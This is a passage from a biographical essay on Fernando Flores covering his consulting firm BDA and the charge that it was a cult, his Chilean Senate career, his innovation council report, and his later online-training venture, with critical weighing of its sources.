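Consulting made Flores far more money than software did. His firm, Business Design Associates (BDA), reached its peak in 2000, with about $50 million a year in billings, 150 employees and offices in the United States, Europe and Latin America. It charged high prices, and Flores said clients usually called only when there was "a big mess".

BDA's consultants usually began by training a client's staff to make explicit requests and answer them with explicit promises. Employees who were asked for a report learned to say "I promise to deliver it by Friday" instead of "I'll get right to it." Flores believed that people feel more bound by obligations they choose than by instructions. Charles Spinosa, a BDA executive, used to ask companies to list their ten most important promises and estimate how many they would keep. The best companies said about 60 per cent and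 ordinary ones about 30 per cent. These figures were managers' guesses, but BDA could use them to sell its services by asking clients to imagine raising their own figure by twenty points.

The training also covered declarations, offers, assertions and assessments. An assertion is a statement that evidence can settle, such as "John has missed his last three client calls." An assessment is a judgement, such as "John is flaky", and a listener can ask what supports it. (The magazine strategy+business reverses these two terms.) Flores wanted colleagues to assess one another openly because he thought politeness in companies hid mistrust.

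Harriet Rubin watched him do this with a group of executives for the magazine *Fast Company* in January 1999, and The Communication Initiative's *Power of Words* reprints parts of her article. Following a script, one executive addressed another by name and gave a negative assessment, then a positive one. The other thanked the speaker, expressed appreciation for their sincerity and proposed to talk about it further. Flores told the group that "we need to produce despair" because it would bring them into contact with reality, and he described waking people up to their blindness as the compassion of the strong. Rubin warns that participants will at first use assessments to gain power or to weaken others, a worry much like the one Suchman had raised about labels.

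The most impressive result comes from an IBM plant that assembled 5,000 electronic circuit boards a day. Before hiring BDA, the plant had already cut the time to launch a new product from 28 days to 14, the industry average. With BDA's help, the plant's average fell to seven days, and it could develop a product in one day if necessary. IBM put the saving at $800,000 a day, which works out to $160 per board. Miguel Sepulveda, who ran the Antofagasta Railway in northern Chile, said the railway doubled its tonnage within three years with the same number of staff. Guillermo Aguero, the former head of the Chilean building-supplies chain Sodimac, credited Flores with showing the company how to compete with Home Depot, which later left South America.

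strategy+business got all these results from clients or people close to Flores, and none has a comparison group. The IBM plant had halved its launch time once without him and might have kept improving. A railway's tonnage depends heavily on how much its customers have to ship, and Home Depot may have had other reasons to leave. Clearer promises quite plausibly save time in a plant where each step can't start until the one before is finished, but these cases cannot show how much of the improvement came from BDA.

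Andrews says that Flores sold BDA in the early 2000s. Vision Consulting, a Dublin firm that Spinosa later joined, acquired limited rights to his methods.

### The charge of a cult

Flores called clients liars, jerks or worse when they broke their commitments. Some of his students spoke in requests, offers and promises all day. Some of his followers had come from est. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster in Silicon Valley, told strategy+business that Flores had given speech act theory an est-like spin and "inadvertently created a business cult". Saffo said he knew several people who had become acolytes and "ruined perfectly good careers".

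Chauncey Bell, Flores's second in command at both Action Technologies and BDA, saw the same bluntness as generosity. "He's always had ambitions for other people that are bigger than their own," Bell said. Bell had worked with Flores for years and knew him far better than Saffo did, but he also had more reason to defend him.

Sepulveda's testimony is more useful, because he was a satisfied client who also described the harm. When he tried the method at home, it was hard on his wife, children and friends, who had not taken the training. He admitted that it can make a person arrogant, and his father warned him not to become "the poster boy for language". This fits Saffo's picture of zealous converts. The word "cult" also suggests that Flores cut people off from their families or stopped them from leaving, but Sepulveda's testimony does not show either, and Saffo did not accuse him of either.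 Some students came back to the workshops year after year, but both loyal customers and devoted followers would do that.

### *Disclosing New Worlds* and coaching

In 1997 Flores published *Disclosing New Worlds* with Spinosa and Hubert Dreyfus, the Heidegger scholar who had helped him at Berkeley. The consulting method taught people to keep promises within an existing business. The book is about how someone changes what other people do and care about, which it calls "making history", and it says that a life spent doing this is the best kind.

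In their account, such a person notices a disharmony, something in ordinary life that does not fit, and keeps exploring it when others would let it go. An entrepreneur responds with a product or business that changes how people live. A social activist draws the public into a cause, as Mothers Against Drunk Driving did through its publicity campaign. A cultural articulator, in the book's terms, gives people a new way to talk about an old virtue, as Martin Luther King Jr. did when he grounded the demand for racial equality in agape, the religious ideal of selfless love. The magazine strategy+business illustrates the entrepreneur with Steve Jobs and iTunes, which did not exist when the book came out in 1997. These examples are all successes, so they do not show how often this kind of persistence fails.

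Flores influenced professional coaching mainly through his courses. Many Logonet graduates set up their own consulting firms, mostly to coach executives, and used his vocabulary of requests, promises and assessments there. Vikki Brock, who has studied the origins of the profession, traces a distinct line of coaching to his brief collaboration with Erhard.

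## Senator, innovation adviser and teacher, since 2001

Flores moved back to Chile in 2000. He no longer had to work full-time to support his family, and he was tired of constant travel and of consulting clients who insisted on seeing him in person. In 2001 voters in Tarapacá, in the far north, elected him to the Senate as a member of the Party for Democracy (PPD), part of the Concertación, the centre-left coalition that had governed since 1990. EveryPolitician, a database of office-holders, lists his term as 11 March 2002 to 11 March 2010.

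Nolte and Sanchez report in *El Senado chileno* that the PPD held only 3 of the 48 Senate seats in August 2002. Ten senators were unelected, among them the retired generals Julio Canessa and Ramón Vega. Flores usually voted with the more liberal wing of his party, but he also approached senators on the right, including former supporters of General Augusto Pinochet, who had led the military government. Politicians still called one another fascists and communists. Flores told strategy+business that he "wanted to reinvent the political reality," and he argued that Chile had to leave the divisions of 1973 behind.

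Andrés Allamand, a right-wing senator who had admired Pinochet as a teenager, told the magazine that Flores showed no hatred over the past. Allamand had reason to praise Flores, who was becoming his ally, but Flores's attitude was apparently not new. Mario Valdivia, an economist who had worked under Flores in the Allende government, remembers him trying to get the left, the right, the army and the church to negotiate before the coup.

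Accounts of his Senate term cover these overtures and his quarrels far more than legislation. He denounced corruption in the government and in his own party, and the press came to treat him as a provocateur. His own behavior reinforced that reputation. In one well-known video, he tears off his microphone and walks out of a television interview because the presenter keeps pressing a question he dislikes.

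### The break with the Concertación

The worst quarrel came in November 2006, over alleged irregularities at Chiledeportes, the state sports agency, and false invoices in the campaign accounts of Guido Girardi, another PPD senator. Flores suspended his party membership. Global Voices' *Chile Seeks Political Transparency* (2006), published on 17 November, dates this to the previous week, shortly after an international ranking named Chile the most transparent country in Latin America.

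Like Flores, the PPD's president, Sergio Bitar, had been a minister under Allende and had gone to prison and into exile. Archivo Chile's *El PPD, la corrupción, Chile Deportes y su crisis interna*, a collection of press articles, includes an interview with him from 19 November. He called the affair "a cocktail of illegalities, errors and stupidities", but flatly denied a claim that ten of the party's deputies had each taken 1.5 million pesos from the sports agency. The party had sent two of its three senators to its internal tribunal: Girardi, whose accounts were in question, and Flores, who had complained. Bitar would not say whether he approved of Flores's conduct, only that nobody in the PPD had to suspend himself to speak.

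President Michelle Bachelet met privately with Flores during the crisis, and he then talked about the meeting on television. Bitar heard of it while boarding a plane in Venezuela and could not believe it.

strategy+business dates Flores's break with the Concertación to 2006 and the launch of his own political project, Chile Primero ("Chile First"), to January 2007. The press articles fit this order, although in November 2006 he had suspended his membership of one party rather than resigned from it, and Bitar still spoke of him as a member.

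*Chile*, Mardones's review of the country's politics in 2007, describes the disastrous start of Transantiago, the capital's new public transport system, and growing indiscipline in a coalition worn out by 17 years in power. Flores contributed to the indiscipline when he and the Christian Democrat senator Adolfo Zaldívar signed a document, promoted by the right-wing opposition, that condemned Transantiago. Another press article kept by Archivo Chile already describes Flores as a former PPD member and quotes the Christian Democrats' leader, Soledad Alvear, who thought the document "extremely serious". Her party expelled Zaldívar in 2007.

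*La desagregación política* (Vergara Vidal, 2011) studies three splits, including Zaldívar's expulsion. It argues that party leaderships had stopped making room for rival leaders, who then looked for support outside the party and justified themselves by attacking its elite. Flores's case partly fits this account. He too attacked his party's leaders when he left, though over corruption rather than a nomination he had failed to get. But the dissidents in the study went on to win votes on their own, while Flores never ran for election again.

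### Chile Primero and the endorsement of Piñera

When Flores launched Chile Primero, people expected him to run for president at the next election. He was also building a following outside parliament. He paid for foundations that campaigned against crony capitalism and promoted business and technology. He built a private school that used his management ideas in teaching and had 2,000 pupils by 2009, and he founded Atina Chile, an internet-based citizens' movement.

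In March 2009 he announced that he would not run for president or for another Senate term. He endorsed Sebastián Piñera, the billionaire candidate of the centre-right. He considered Piñera a capable manager, and Piñera had taken up many of his proposals. Some of his former colleagues and supporters on the left called the endorsement a betrayal, and Santiago newspapers covered their attacks extensively. Critics also accused Piñera of having profited from secret links with Pinochet.

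Flores dismissed all this as "typical political bullshit". He said he did not want to help keep the country divided, and pointed out that the United States, Germany and Japan were doing business together five years after a brutal war.

As a former prisoner of the dictatorship, he could say this with more authority than most. But the comparison leaves out that Germany and Japan had lost the war and that the victors put many of their leaders on trial, whereas Pinochet stayed on as head of the army for eight years after handing over the presidency. The journalist Patricia Verdugo, in an article of November 2006 that Archivo Chile reprints, wrote that the Concertación had agreed in 1989 not to investigate the dictatorship's administration, including the plunder of state firms during their privatisation. She traced the corruption scandals to this agreement, after which, she argued, anyone with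 enough power could expect to get away with stealing. If she is right, Flores's two causes conflict, because ending corruption would require reopening part of the past that he wanted to leave behind. A wish for reconciliation also doesn't explain why he had to back the right's candidate, Piñera, a choice he justified by Piñera's abilities.

Piñera won, and on 31 March 2010, less than three weeks after Flores's Senate term ended, he made Flores president of the National Innovation Council for Competitiveness. This public-private body, founded in 2005, advised Chile's president on innovation policy. The appointment may have been partly a reward, but Flores also had thirty years' experience in computing and business.

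### *Surfing Towards the Future*

The National Council on Innovation for Competitiveness had the formal task of proposing a strategy for the next 12 years. In his letter at the front of the council's *Surfing Towards the Future* (2013), Flores explains that its members began by disagreeing with the task, because they were convinced that "strategies are impossible in an era of accelerated changes". They instead offered "strategic orientations", which identify dangers and opportunities that might affect what a country does now, whereas a plan sets goals and a straight path to them.

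The council described innovation as the appearance in history of new practices that change or displace old ones. It also rejected the usual formula that science, technology and creativity add up to innovation. People brewed beer and built steam engines before scientists could explain either, and much research never leads to a product.

The main example is the chemist Louis Pasteur. In the middle of the 19th century, an alcohol producer in Lille asked him why some of his barrels were turning sour. Under a microscope, Pasteur found tiny organisms next to the yeast. Scientists had known of such creatures for two hundred years but had not understood their significance. Pasteur suspected that they were producing the acid, and he had to invent new laboratory techniques to show it. If they could sour alcohol, they might also cause disease. Vaccines and an industry to make them followed, and ordinary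 people began to wash their hands to prevent disease. The council calls Pasteur's moment of suspicion a *fulgor*, a sudden brightness that shows new possibilities. It credits his receptiveness more than his genius, since he depended on the chemistry, instruments and worries of his time.

The council then divides innovation into six "horizons", which exist side by side and are not meant as steps in a fixed order.

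| Horizon | Work that belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selling established products | The daily business of most firms |
| 2 | Opening a market for a new product | The iPhone |
| 3 | Developing prototypes for possible customers | Shale gas, from the first horizontal drilling in 1991 to a profitable method in 1998 |
| 4 | Looking for uses of a scientific principle, without a practical goal yet | A tough glass that Corning invented in the 1960s and later made for the iPhone |
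| 5 | Basic science | The telescopes at Paranal, in northern Chile |
| 6 | The first glimpse of a possibility | Pasteur's sour barrels |

Managers earn their bonuses on the first horizon and neglect the others until it is too late. The scheme also shows why one measure of success cannot suit every project. A firm with a new product is trying to find customers quickly, whereas the council would judge a laboratory by the quality of its contacts with other researchers, companies and schools.

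According to the council, Chile's main obstacle was cultural. Some Chileans were complacent and trusted that steady growth would continue, others anxiously chased every change, and most were indifferent. The council recommended the attitude of a surfer, who cannot control the sea or predict how a wave will break, but studies the waves, trains constantly and knows when to wait.

This attitude requires a kind of conversation that Flores's software and courses had largely left out. For two decades he had taught companies to hold "pragmatic" conversations, in which people make offers, accept requests and commit themselves to goals. He now wrote that Chilean firms were good at these but bad at "world-opening" conversations, in which people listen without trying to control the outcome and take seriously a vague sense that something is wrong. The council's example is Pablo Neruda's "Ode to the Air"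 (1954), in which the poet worries that people will one day sell air in cans. The council based this advice for the whole country on the idea of disharmony from *Disclosing New Worlds*.

### What the council asked of the state

The council thought governments could not bring about innovation from the top down, so it wanted the state to coordinate conversations among scientists, companies, public bodies and people abroad. One of its examples was ageing, which Chileans were treating mostly as a matter of health. Longer lives also affect pensions, jobs, cities and families, and the council expected the retirement age to rise above 65. It wanted officials to raise such questions years before they became urgent.

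The National Council on Innovation for Competitiveness also made requests that were easier to act on. It asked Congress and the government to protect long-term projects from the yearly budget debate. Public money would fund basic research, venture capital would fund the middle stages, and banks would fund the last. The state would also adjust laws as new industries appeared, and award scholarships with more thought to the lasting contacts students make abroad.

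The council also wanted to repeat Chile's success in astronomy, where clear skies had attracted foreign telescopes, which brought scientists and students. The country had other "natural laboratories", such as its deserts, glaciers and earthquakes. Its earthquakes had released more than 40 per cent of the world's seismic energy in a century.

The budget proposal is definite enough for a finance minister to accept or refuse, but "coordinating conversations" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which ones officials should join or how they could tell whether joining had helped. The council partly admits this when it writes that general principles for arranging institutions may be impossible and that the state will have to take up each conversation as it comes. It also says it is not making predictions, so its judgement is hard to check now that 2025 has passed. It did warn that graphene,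 a form of carbon, was becoming a serious competitor to copper, like the rival that once ruined Chile's saltpetre industry, but copper is still Chile's most important export.

Flores presented the report to Piñera on 6 August 2013. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2013), a former IBM executive and friend of Flores who had seen a draft, called it excellent and unlike any innovation document he had read, with more literary language than usual. He thought its findings also applied to the United States. The council itself complained that many Chileans heard talk of innovation as the distant discourse of an elite, and the report's literary style, with terms such as *fulgors* and "insinuations", was unlikely to change their minds.

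Flores left the council in September 2013, a month after the presentation, and asked his successors to carry on the work as in a relay race. The council, by then renamed the National Council of Innovation for Development, later produced another strategy, *Science, technology and innovation for a new sustainable and inclusive development pact* (2017). It included praise from Juan Claro, who had sat on the council under Flores, and from Andrés Couve, whom Flores's council had thanked for his help. The economist Klaus Schmidt-Hebbel commended its "concrete proposals", whereas Flores had asked people to read his report as a conversation about Chile. Some of the same people stayed involved, but this does not show that any government adopted what Flores's council had recommended.

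### Pluralistic Networks and social media

Flores kept teaching while he was a senator. In 2009 he charged $2,500 for a three-day workshop in San Francisco. He spoke without notes and asked each student to make an offer to the class, to an employer and to the world, then gave each a blunt assessment in private. He told one participant, "I can see that you are not adept at social situations."

That year he was also starting a company in Berkeley, later called Pluralistic Networks. His daughter Gloria, a lawyer, was chief executive, and he was chief technology officer. He used "pluralistic network" to mean an enterprise whose members live in different countries, come from different cultures and professions, and work together in a shared online world. The company would teach them to make offers, build trust and cope with setbacks. Flores told strategy+business that it would produce measurable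 results in weeks, whereas his course in the 1980s had taken three years.

Flores used *World of Warcraft*, an online game in which players form groups to defeat opponents too strong for any one of them, as his laboratory. The game suits his theory well because a player who agrees to heal the others during a fight has made a promise, and the group finds out within minutes whether he can keep it. In an office, that might take weeks, and a failure would do more harm. Flores did not think that play alone taught anyone to lead. He said of people he knew who had played for thousands of hours, "They were idiots before and they are bigger idiots after." He believed they needed a plan, which his courses would supply.

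He had already tried the game in Chile. País Digital, a foundation he had created to spread technology in schools, sponsored 40 students to play it in English to see whether their English improved. Flores also demonstrated it to a dozen chief executives in Santiago, after passing round a Kindle, which none of them had handled before. The magazine doesn't report the students' results, and the promise of measurable gains within weeks was a forecast for a company that had barely started.

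Flores was interested in online worlds but not optimistic about them. "The people who invented this technology have no idea of its problems," he said of social media in 2009, adding that this was typical throughout history. He worried that young people were creating identities online without thinking about the long-term consequences. Protesters in Iran had organised through social networks after the election that June, but the same tools helped repressive governments track their opponents and let terrorists publish to the whole world.

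These were sensible worries, and he raised them early. He proposed training people to handle such changes, "a discipline that I want to create". Training might help a teenager who is about to post something unwise, but it does much less for a protester whom the police are tracking through a website. The protester needs different technology or different laws.

Web searches turned up no statement by Flores about AI from 2022 or later.
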